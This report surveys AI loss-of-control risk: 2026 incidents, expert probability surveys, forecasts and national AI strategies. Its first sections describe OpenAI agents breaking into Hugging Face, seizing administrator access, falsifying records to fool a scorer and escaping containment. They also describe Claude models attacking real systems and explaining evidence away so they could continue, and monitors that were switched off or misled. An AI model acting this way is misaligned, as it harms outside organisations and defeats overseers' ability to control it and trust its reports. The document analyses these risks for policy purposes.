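The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it could detect that they had not found the answers in the intended way. Many news reports said they were trying to steal the answers, but they had worked out how to produce them within hours of setting up the board. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the answers were found, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

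The agents achieved more together than they could have alone. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments whose results would help the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few refused. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

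The investigators studied agents' records and found that at least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying them. About 7% of the records contained small falsified passages. In every case they saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, and the investigators found no plan to deceive people. But human overseers may rely on the same records, so the falsified passages could mislead them too.

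Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, Emily Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Meanwhile, the agents had returned to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests after a security alert on July 19, and a day later it found that its own agents were responsible.

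OpenAI blames the break-in on both the model's training and weak supervision. During one training run, the model increasingly probed its surroundings and contacted other agents, and some of the cheating earned rewards. The safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products and the monitors that read an agent's reasoning were both off. In later experiments, the settings OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made attacks on its infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved the monitors used in the investigation after it knew what to look for.

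The independent account is also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on July 7 to 13, so they did not cover the earlier events in training or the later attack on OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, although they report that they disclosed anything important it withheld.

### The August pause

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model the company was about to release, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety policy. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level.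 OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the security of its research systems and moved staff to safety work. In its account of the incident, OpenAI says it is also building more isolated sandboxes and using its own models to test the barriers. After an alert of the highest severity, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

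The pause shows that the company was willing to delay valuable work. At the time, Washington had hardly responded, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. The 30-minute rule solves only part of the July problem, because the 30 minutes start when an alert reaches the staff. In July, about a week passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

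### Incidents at other developers

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. The company later found records that this search had missed, which included another incident from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

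In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they were using was simulated.

In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. A newer monitor would have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify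 the systems as simulated.

Another Anthropic model did stop once it identified its target as real. But when researchers reran the episode, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

In a separate British test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is not directly comparable with the six in 141,006, because those runs included several models and it is unclear how many had a working internet connection. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website.

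Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted this way only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show how they would treat a real target.

### Do staged scenarios invite the behaviour they find?

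Critics of the controlled tests argue that researchers give a model an urgent goal, leave a forbidden shortcut open and then report that the model took it. Apollo's results partly support this, since the stated goal affected how often GPT-5 deceived people. A model may also behave differently if it notices it is being tested. OpenAI found that some models reason about this at length and sometimes draw the wrong conclusion, for instance that the testers will reward obedience to a dangerous instruction when they want a refusal. This could make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

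This objection applies only partly to the 2026 incidents. Nobody at OpenAI designed a scenario in which 1,200 agents would find one another, and Anthropic did not mean to connect its models to the internet. The organisations the models attacked had no part in the tests. But these cases were not typical of everyday use, because the developers had told the models to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a broader set of 44 incidents, collected by METR, in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

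Some critics accept the facts but deny that the agents rebelled. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that they acted of their own will. But an agent that attacks strangers in pursuit of a test score is dangerous whether or not it has a will of its own, and the article accepts that such software can do terrible damage.

A related criticism is that people caused the incident. Leah Siskind, a former US homeland security official, points out in *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026) that people lowered the safety limits, designed the test environment and gave the agents the tool that led to the internet. This is correct, and better decisions could have prevented the attack. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox and expected it to hold. If safety depends on people never making such mistakes, more capable agents will have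 more chances to exploit them.

### What outside reviewers concluded

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues through a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment the company has not noticed is very unlikely.

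METR published its judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that the company had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

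If the models were safe mainly because they could not do enough damage, this agreement becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. The review does not cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers AI that speeds up AI research. It again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so other experts cannot check the estimate.

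Reviewers can get such access only if the companies agree. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not, and it removed nothing. It has since promised METR much wider access, including for an investigation of its four incidents.

### Lessons from older control systems

Engineers studied failures of automatic systems long before language models existed. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because the software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software each worked much as designed, but the way they interacted caused the crash.

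*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses an accident-analysis method to study loss of control over AI. The method treats any supervised system as a loop. A controller, which can be a person, a machine or an organisation, gives commands, and sensors report the results. The controller uses these reports to estimate the system's state. Control fails when the system moves outside its safe limits, which can happen because a sensor is missing, the estimate is wrong or a command arrives too late.

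To use the method, engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then map who controls what and look for commands that would be unsafe to give or to omit. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command or omission could happen.

The July incident fits this description. OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but they were not running during these tests, so a sensor was missing. The people who dealt with the crash did not know what the message board meant, so they misunderstood what was happening. They repaired the store and restarted the tests, and the agents soon found another way out. A company that fixed only the model would leave the other faults in place.

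The comparison does not hold for a system that works against its own controls. Unlike the lander's legs, which did not try to mislead the software, OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Barrett and colleagues do not try to solve misalignment. They have not fully worked out the method for groups of agents or self-improving systems, and they consider it an open question whether it would work for AGI.

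### How far is this from a lasting loss of control?

On Stix and colleagues' scale, the 2026 incidents look like Deviations, although the Hugging Face attack was unusually serious for one. OpenAI could not direct its agents while unaware of what they were doing, but it regained control soon after it noticed. It reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

For a loss of control to last, agents would have to keep running after their developers tried to stop them. They would need computers the developers could not switch off, a way to pay for them, and the ability to withstand a determined search by companies and governments. They would also need a reason to continue after the task ended. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and much of the attack died down when their runs finished. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents.

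METR examined part of this gap in early 2026 by testing whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run without their developer's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary. The models in that study are now several generations old.

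An investigator of the July attack, writing in the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. A handful of incidents is too few to tell how soon agents could survive an attempt to shut them down. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to be as capable soon as those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI ended the attack by stopping agents on its own machines, but no developer can do that to a model that other people have downloaded.

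## How likely do experts think loss of control is, and how soon?

People regained control after each of the 2026 incidents. A lasting loss of control has never happened, so nobody can estimate its likelihood from past cases, and the available figures are expert judgements. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period up to 2070, but governments usually plan for the next five or ten years. Since 2025, researchers have surveyed three groups of experts about that nearer period, and a few prominent people have made forecasts for the next one to three years.

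### The Australian survey of 2025

In August 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns for AI regulation, published its *AI Legislation Stress Test*. Lead author Greg Sadler and his colleagues asked 64 experts about five threats from AI. The experts came from universities, law firms and AI labs, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Australia has no national risk assessment, so the researchers used the method from Britain's. The experts judged how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm would be, and whether current government measures were adequate.

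Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in economic cost. Loss of control meant that an AI lab loses control of a model because the model copies itself, improves itself or gets past its containment. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, gives these results:

| Threat | Current measures are inadequate | At least a 55% chance of moderate harm within five years | At least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs if it happens |
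|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents, which fail at the task or fake the result | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Agents that exceed their authority | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of models that anyone can download | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The experts considered loss of control the least likely of the five threats and the most dangerous. They put its likelihood at 10–20%, according to The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), and 54% of them expected more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs if it happened. This result depends on how the threats are categorised, because an agent that breaks into a database its user never mentioned counts as exceeding its authority, although some definitions would call that loss of control too.

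A five-year figure is easier to compare with other estimates as a yearly rate. If the risk is the same every year, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − five-year risk)^(1/5)

A five-year risk of 15%, the middle of the range, is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 3.2% if the risk is the same each year. The chance of five years without the event is then 85%, and the fifth root of 0.85 is 0.968. The ends of the range give yearly risks of 2.1% and 4.4%. Assuming a steady rate is a simplification, because the risk would probably grow as AI became more capable.

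The harm threshold is also low. A$20 million was about US$13 million at the time, roughly a hundredth of the damage that Stix and colleagues used as the threshold for a national-level event. OpenAI's agents got past their containment in July 2026, less than a year after the survey. A similar incident would count if it did enough damage in Australia, even if engineers ended it the same week.

The Strategist describes loss of control as similar to pandemics in likelihood and consequence on the British scale. This comparison is shaky because it combines the 10–20% chance of at least moderate harm with the typical severity rating, which was "catastrophic". An expert might think a A$30 million incident fairly likely and 1,000 deaths very unlikely, and the published results contain no estimate for the chance of the larger event.

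### The Delphi study led from MIT

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a far higher threshold for harm. It followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

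The researchers divided AI risks into 24 kinds, and each expert estimated the severity of only the kinds they knew about. For each one, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Someone might put 30 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor, 20 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

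Experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones was 9%, assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. That was eight points lower than their estimate without such efforts, which implies about 17% if nothing changes, or 3.7% a year. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

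This category is wider than loss of control. It would include, for example, a misaligned trading system that lost $100 billion before its owners switched it off. The researchers put people gradually handing decisions over to AI in a separate category.

The method may also push the figures up. The 9% and 17% are averages, which a few very worried people can raise a lot. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says 90%, the average is 13.5%. People dividing points among five boxes may also be reluctant to leave one empty. Even with pragmatic efforts, all 24 risks received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including exposure to offensive content. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer such a survey.

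The Australian experts gave a 10–20% chance to an event that could involve ten deaths, while the international experts gave about 17% to one that would usually involve a million deaths or thousands of times the financial loss. The Australian question also counted only harm in Australia. Even so, the similar figures probably reflect general concern more than a careful judgement about each threshold.

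### American security officials

The third survey shows how worried people in national security were before the Hugging Face attack became public. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The survey closed on July 15, 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work.

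The median respondent put the chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years at 33%, equivalent to 3.9% a year. A quarter of respondents put the ten-year chance at 15% or less, and another quarter put it at 75% or more.

However, only one in four respondents gave a probability of 10% or more to a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, even though that question covered more than twice as long a period as the one about control. Many must therefore have meant a milder event when they answered the question about control. Some may have meant a gradual loss, since 39% named people slowly handing over decisions to AI as a leading threat.

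The three surveys produced similar figures, but this is less impressive because they are not fully independent. Alexander Saeri, who led the Delphi study, contributed to the Australian report. Greg Sadler and Mariami Tkeshelashvili co-authored the Delphi study, and many of its co-authors served on its panel.

### Forecasts for the next few years

Some of the most alarming recent forecasts come from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports.

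Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens in the world. Even the US president would have no more chance of stopping them than one person has of stopping the US army, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow.

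By November he described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", in an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. This may not be much of an increase, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms. But he gave reasons for greater concern, chiefly AI's results in mathematics and evidence that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

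Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reports that Christiano's highest estimate of the chance of a takeover, about 50%, assumes that people build AI as fast as they can. Christiano hopes and expects that they will be more careful. He calls all his estimates subjective opinions and has no mathematical model behind them.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many leading AI researchers and executives, has predicted when AI will reach certain capabilities but has not given a probability of AI takeover. On November 13 he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away", as quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He expects a harder milestone, AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030,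 according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

Patel called a takeover "very plausible" in an October interview quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). He was imagining AI systems that are smarter, faster and more numerous than people and still as willing to falsify evidence as OpenAI's agents were in July. Some of his confidence about timing comes from conversations that others can't check. In the same interview, he said someone at Anthropic expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months but would not say why.

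Demis Hassabis expects AGI, by Google DeepMind's demanding definition, within three years, as Free Press Journal reported in October.

### How the timelines have moved

The largest surveys of AI researchers are now mainly of historical interest. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the researchers' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2047.

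Individual forecasts have also shortened. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. His newer forecast of one in three within a year may concern a different milestone, but it is clearly much shorter. Patel gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040 on the Limitless Podcast in July 2025. The American security practitioners had longer timelines than either man has now. Among them, 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032, with superintelligence following about five years later.

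Christiano admits that his most obvious forecasting error has been expecting slower progress than occurred. But people who revise their forecasts after every surprise can overshoot, and a few months of impressive results in mathematics may be weak evidence about progress in work that depends on slow experiments.

### Why the numbers differ

Converted to yearly rates, the main estimates look surprisingly similar.

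| Source | Event | Period | Probability | Yearly rate, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors | Loss of control that causes more than nine deaths or A$20 million in costs in Australia | 5 years | 10–20% | 2.1–4.4% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Misaligned AI that causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 5 years | about 17% | 3.7% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | 10 years | 33% | 3.9% |
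| Christiano, September 2026, in Infobae | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% | 5.3% |

The events are so different that at least some of the probabilities should be far apart. If loss of control on Christiano's scale has a yearly risk of 5%, an incident that costs A$20 million should be much more likely than that. The probabilities are close together partly because each group answered only its own question, so nobody had to make the answers consistent.

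Saeri and colleagues note that participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures, putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The best-known tournament, held in 2022 before most people had used a chatbot, counted only events that killed about 800 million people. The stricter definition and the earlier date explain some of the gap, but the choice of participants probably matters too. Experienced forecasters have often been right about elections and wars, where they get frequent feedback, but that skill may not carry over to a technology with no precedent. AI risk specialists know the systems better, but many chose the field because they were already worried.

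Small changes in wording can also change the answer. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the chance that this happens because people cannot control AI, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

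Waiting for evidence will not settle the disagreement quickly. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of losing control at 3.2% and another puts it at 1%. The chance of five years without a loss of control is then 85% by the first estimate and 95% by the second. Someone who initially found the two experts equally credible would, after five such years, still give the first a 47% chance of being right. Forecasts about capabilities are much easier to check, because Patel's date of 2030 and Hassabis's three-year horizon are both close.

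### What policy can rest on these estimates

The estimates are too rough to justify ranking loss of control above or below another emergency because of a few percentage points, but they support preparations that make sense across the whole plausible range. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is only 0.1%, the expected cost is $100 million a year. An office that removed a tenth of this risk for $10 million a year would just pay for itself. At the Delphi study's 3.7%, it would save 37 times its cost.

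The case for more expensive policies depends much more on which experts are right. A long halt to the development of frontier models could cost many billions of dollars and delay useful medicines. It is easy to justify if a takeover is as likely as Christiano fears, but much harder if the tournament forecasters are closer to the truth. Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Their own estimates for misaligned AI are 17% if governments and companies do not act and 9% if they take modest measures. This suggests that the experts think such measures could remove nearly half the risk, but the researchers did not specify the measures, so a minister cannot tell from the result which ones to adopt.

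The early forecasts deserve more weight in planning than their probability alone suggests. A government that needs three years to pass a law and staff an office will act too late if it plans around later forecasts and Christiano is right. If he is wrong, planning around his forecast will mean the office opens somewhat earlier than needed.

Governments can investigate two problems raised in the survey answers without first agreeing on how likely a takeover is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that their respondents knew of no institution with the means to act on a warning sign of lost control. When asked whether operators could detect an agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 26% said this would be difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was set up.

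## What do surveys of national AI strategies find?

Governments publish their AI strategies, so anyone can check whether they address loss of control. Several research teams have reviewed dozens of these strategies. Only one team checked specifically for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in May 2025 it reported that official documents from 11 countries and the European Union did not address it. That is too sweeping, because at least three of the documents it listed mention general AI, though only briefly. The larger surveys don't settle the question, because most sorted strategies by themes such as growth, ethics and data and had no category for loss of control.

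### A search for AGI in official documents

Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, studied documents from Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the UK, the United States and the EU. They chose them because the documents were freely available online, so the sample does not represent governments in general. They defined AGI as AI with general cognitive capabilities "comparable to or beyond human intelligence", which includes superintelligence.

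Part of the study was a word count. The team took ten terms from academic writing about AI: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, explainable and ethic. For each term they calculated

frequency = number of times the term occurs ÷ total number of words

In the Australian documents, "risk" made up 0.885% of all words. The table gives some of the results as mentions per 10,000 words.

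| Documents | "risk" | "safe" | "ethic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 89 | 68 | 23 |
| EU AI Act | 89 | 20 | 2 |
| UK | 74 | 51 | 4 |
| Canada | 53 | 20 | 0 |
| United States | 52 | 30 | 2 |
| South Africa | 17 | 20 | 53 |
| Norway | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| China | 5 | 14 | 9 |

The team also read the documents to compare how governments handle risk, transparency, auditing, public participation and changes to their rules. They concluded that none of the countries' documents addressed AGI.

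A government can mention risk often without discussing AGI, because the word covers so much. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, so "risk" appears whenever the law refers to one of these categories. The American documents cover how federal agencies should manage the risks of AI systems they use. Neither count of the word "risk" distinguishes concern about a biased benefits decision from concern about a system that nobody could switch off.

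Koundouri and colleagues also counted 1,639 academic papers on AI law and 1,015 on AGI. The number on AI law is growing faster, which they take as a reason to hope that governments will cope with AGI. The inference is weak, because a paper on AI law may have nothing to do with AGI and legislators may never read it.

### Problems with the method

The ten terms did not include AGI, superintelligence, loss of control or human oversight, so the word count cannot show that any of these was missing. The claim about AGI is based on the team's reading of the documents, and they do not explain how they searched for it. Even a perfect search for AGI would not have shown whether the strategies address loss of control, because a government could worry about losing control of an AI system that falls well short of AGI.

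The choice of documents is a bigger problem. Koundouri and colleagues included laws, bills, guidelines and memos as well as strategies. For the United States, they used two memos from April 2025 about how federal agencies should use and buy AI. For China, they listed rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and weather services, but not the 2017 national AI plan. India's list includes an information technology law from 2000, which nobody would expect to mention AGI.

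Judging by China's figures, the word count seems to have covered even fewer documents than the list. Every figure in China's row is close to 0%, 0.046%, 0.093% or 0.139%, which would result from zero, one, two or three mentions in a text of about 2,160 words. That is very short for a set of regulations, so the team probably counted only one, in which "risk" appeared once. Russia has no row, although its documents are on the list.

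The paper also notes that AGI has no consistent working definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a policy deals with it adequately. This is less of a problem when checking whether a document mentions the subject at all.

### Exceptions in Russia, India and the UK

Russia's national AI strategy, part of the presidential decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), names AGI as one of the aims of "prospective" AI techniques and describes creating it as a complex scientific problem. The strategy says that solving this problem could bring benefits, but also "negative consequences caused by the social and technological changes" that accompany AI. This acknowledges possible harm but is too vague to count as a warning about loss of control.

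Russia's 2021 *AI Ethics Code* comes closer. Its clause "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems" encourages developers and others who work with AI to share information about possible designs for general AI systems and to prevent the threats such systems carry. The clause also puts the use of general AI under state control. The code does not describe the threats, and it covers only civilian AI. Companies join the code voluntarily and break no law if they ignore the clause.

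India's 2018 *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, from the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, defines general AI and superintelligence in a short technical introduction. NITI Aayog reported that most experts thought general AI was "a long way off". The introduction does not treat either technology as a risk, and the chapter on ethics, privacy and security deals mainly with issues such as fairness, transparency and personal data.

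Koundouri and colleagues write in their conclusion that the term "AGI" appears in none of the laws they examined. This may be true of the abbreviation, since India's strategy uses "General AI" and the English translation of Russia's spells out the full phrase. But in their abstract they make the broader claim that the documents do not address the issue, and the Russian texts contradict that claim.

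The clearest exception is the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), which is not on the list and was published more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. In it, ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". "Non-aligned" here means roughly the same as "misaligned", so the sentence refers to the danger that worries researchers such as Carlsmith.

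The Office for AI, a government unit, was to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety and risks. Central government was also to work with the security services on treating "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". On the four questions for reading such documents, Britain named the danger and made a body responsible for looking into it, but only promised an assessment. Coordinating an assessment is a modest task for a risk that ministers said could bring unforeseeable changes to the world.

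The strategy's stated aim was to make Britain "a global AI superpower" within ten years. In the governance chapter, the UK government discussed bias, fairness, accountability, privacy and cybersecurity, and promised a white paper on whether existing regulators could handle them. A researcher summarising the strategy's main themes could easily have left out the sentence about AGI.

Koundouri and colleagues used two newer British documents: a 2025 plan for spreading the use of AI and a bill in the House of Lords. Their finding for Britain can therefore be correct for those documents but still mislead readers who take it to describe British policy since 2021.

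### Whether the broader surveys could have detected it

The largest comparison, *How countries write their AI futures* by Antoine and Chalmers, covers 56 countries. They took each country's most recent strategy from x.Machina, a database they co-founded, and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They scored the text as a whole instead of counting keywords, so a government could get credit for a subject whatever words it used.

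They then used the scores to build two measures. The first was the balance between ethics and regulation and growth and innovation. The second was how strongly the text stressed practical delivery, for instance through public services and data infrastructure. The countries fell into four groups that hardly matched the usual political blocs. The United States was grouped with Bangladesh, Brazil and Sweden, while China was grouped with India, Japan and Estonia.

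This scheme could not have shown whether a strategy discussed loss of control. A passage about AI escaping human oversight would probably have raised a country's score for ethics or regulation, just as a passage about biased hiring software would.

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, came slightly closer. They recorded whether each of 34 national plans discussed "risks" and "AI security", among other subjects. But they did not record which risks, so a plan that warned of losing control of AI would have looked the same in their data as one that warned of unfair lending.

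Their results also depend heavily on the choice of documents. Denford and colleagues put Canada in a group that typically discussed regulation but not risks. In the word count by Koundouri and colleagues, "risk" was slightly more common in the Canadian documents than in the American ones, probably because they included a paper explaining a proposed Canadian law on AI, and such a law has to define the risks it covers. Antoine and Chalmers similarly warn that the United States would move on their map if they replaced the 2025 Action Plan with legislative recommendations from March 2026.

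Studies of the stories governments tell about AI are more open to unexpected themes. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all from 2017 to 2020. The researchers read the documents closely without a fixed list of topics and grouped the main themes under four headings: the inevitability of AI, the need for it, uncertainty and leadership. Governments in all four countries presented AI as an unstoppable force and then offered to lead their people through the disruption.

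This method could have picked up fear of losing control under the heading of uncertainty. But Bareis and Katzenbach kept only the headings that all four countries shared, so a warning in one country's plan could have been dropped. They were also studying how governments argue rather than which dangers they prepare for. They call the "always imminent advent" of general AI a myth, meaning a story whose influence does not depend on whether it is true. Researchers with this approach might record a warning about general AI as rhetoric.

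Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, did similar work on 22 strategies from 21 European countries. They also interviewed policymakers and spent six months observing three committees draft strategies. They found that the strategies' writers deliberately combined fear with hope to make action feel urgent. The researchers would probably have noticed a vivid warning about uncontrollable AI.

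Their paper does state in its introduction that policy documents "appeal to concepts such as superintelligence", but it cites Bostrom's 2014 book for this, not a strategy. The statement is not one of the paper's results, so it does not establish that any of the 21 governments wrote about superintelligence.

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed existing strategy documents to draw lessons for the United States. Their work covered AGI and superintelligence from the start. They then proposed six model strategies and several steps that would make sense under any of them. Passages about loss of control would have been relevant, but they wanted to help design a strategy rather than count how many governments mention a danger. They concluded that Washington was paying relatively little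 attention to a comprehensive national strategy, even after the release of the 2025 Action Plan.

*The MIT AI Governance Map*, run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, has the best-designed categories, but it covers mostly laws and proposals. It uses a language model to rate about 1,000 documents against a list of AI risks. The list includes AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, which is also a category in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do the rating.

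According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the documents most often covered security weaknesses, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. The five risks they covered least included the welfare of AI systems, dangers from many interacting agents and the concentration of power. Misaligned goals ranked between these two groups, which suggests that people who draft laws have not ignored the problem.

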